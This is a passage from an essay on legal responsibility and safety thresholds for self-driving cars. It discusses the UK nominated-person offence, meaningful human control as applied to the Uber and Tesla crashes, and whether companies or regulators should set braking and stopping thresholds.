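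This could create a new crumple zone inside the company, with the nominated person taking the blame for its failures. If the company provides false information, the nominated person also commits the basic offence unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager is guilty only if they agreed to the offence or connived in it, which is harder to prove. When the court considers the nominated person's guilt, it must ignore the company's own defence of reasonable precautions, so in principle it could acquit the company and convict the employee. The nominated person must consent to the role, and anyone offered it has reason to ask whether they will have the authority to stop a misleading report from going out.

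### Was anyone in meaningful control?

Meaningful human control, the idea behind the steering experiment described earlier, requires a system to respond to human reasons and its actions to be traceable to a person. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out these two conditions in 2018 and added that this person must understand what the system can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for it.

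The Uber car failed the first condition because its software detected a pedestrian but did not treat her as a reason to brake until far too late. The second condition concerns knowledge and a sense of responsibility, which were probably in different people. Vasquez knew that watching the road was her job, but she couldn't see that the software kept discarding the pedestrian's earlier positions. Uber's engineers knew how the braking delay worked, but perhaps none of them felt responsible for what would happen if the operator looked away during it.

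If the plaintiffs are right about the Key Largo crash, the same was true there, because McGee was responsible as the driver but misunderstood what the car would do for him, while Tesla understood the system but left the responsibility with him. If Tesla is right, McGee knew enough about the system, and responsibility for the crash goes no further than him.

This is more useful for designing a system than for punishing people afterwards. It can show before a crash that nobody both understands a threshold and answers for it. But it doesn't determine how much anyone should pay, and a company could appear to satisfy it by merely naming someone.

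### Should companies set their own thresholds?

Companies know their own cars far better than any ministry does. A safe minimum detection range depends on the sensors, the brakes and the software, so a number written for one design can be wrong for another, and the right value may change with the next update. Public rules change more slowly. For example, raising the speed cap in UN Regulation 157 took two years.

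But the company that chooses a threshold also pays for being cautious. In the earlier invented example, the harm scores were 100 for driving into a hazard, 5 for pulling over in time and 1 for pulling over needlessly, which gave a threshold of about 1%. Suppose the company bears the whole cost of a needless stop, in refunds and annoyed passengers, but only a fifth of the harm in the other two cases, because victims and public services bear the rest. Its own best threshold is then

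1 / (1 + 20 − 1) = 5%

The company would let its cars keep driving at up to five times the level of risk that is best for everyone, even if nobody was reckless or dishonest.

A company may also have reason to set the threshold too low. When the car had to stop in a motorway lane, a needless stop scored 20 and a justified one 25, which gave a threshold of about 21%. If the company bears all of the harm from driving into a hazard but only a quarter of the harm from blocking the lane, its best threshold falls to about 5%. Its cars would then stop in traffic too readily, and other drivers and ambulance crews would bear the rest of the harm. Making companies pay only for crashes could therefore lead to more blocked roads.

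If a threshold is public, companies can design for the test. Volkswagen did this with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only while the test lasted. Even without cheating, a self-driving car could pass every published scenario and still drive poorly in situations that fall between them. A private threshold can also be gamed, because the company can move it the week before a release or change what counts as an incident, and nobody outside will know.

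Secrecy makes this worse. The companies that told Senator Markey about their remote workers chose their own limits on delay and would not reveal how often the workers step in. British law would only partly help. The government could demand this information and would have to publish a yearly report on how self-driving cars perform, but an official who passed on a company's data without authorisation would commit an offence. Some confidentiality is reasonable, because a full list of the conditions that make a car stop would also help anyone who wanted to stop one.

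Who should set a threshold probably depends on who can observe the result. People outside the car can judge an illegally passed school bus, a blocked lane or an unanswered emergency call without understanding the software. Public authorities can set and publish limits for these, as California did when it gave companies 30 seconds to connect a first responder to a human. Values inside the software, such as the shortest acceptable detection range, are better left to the company, provided that it files them with the regulator before release, explains them and reports every change.

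Filing a threshold with a regulator would make it much harder to rewrite after a crash. Officials would not become better engineers than the company's own, and a regulator with a small staff might never read most of what it received. In Uber's case, filing would have disclosed the one-second delay to someone outside the company in time to ask what the operator was supposed to do during it.
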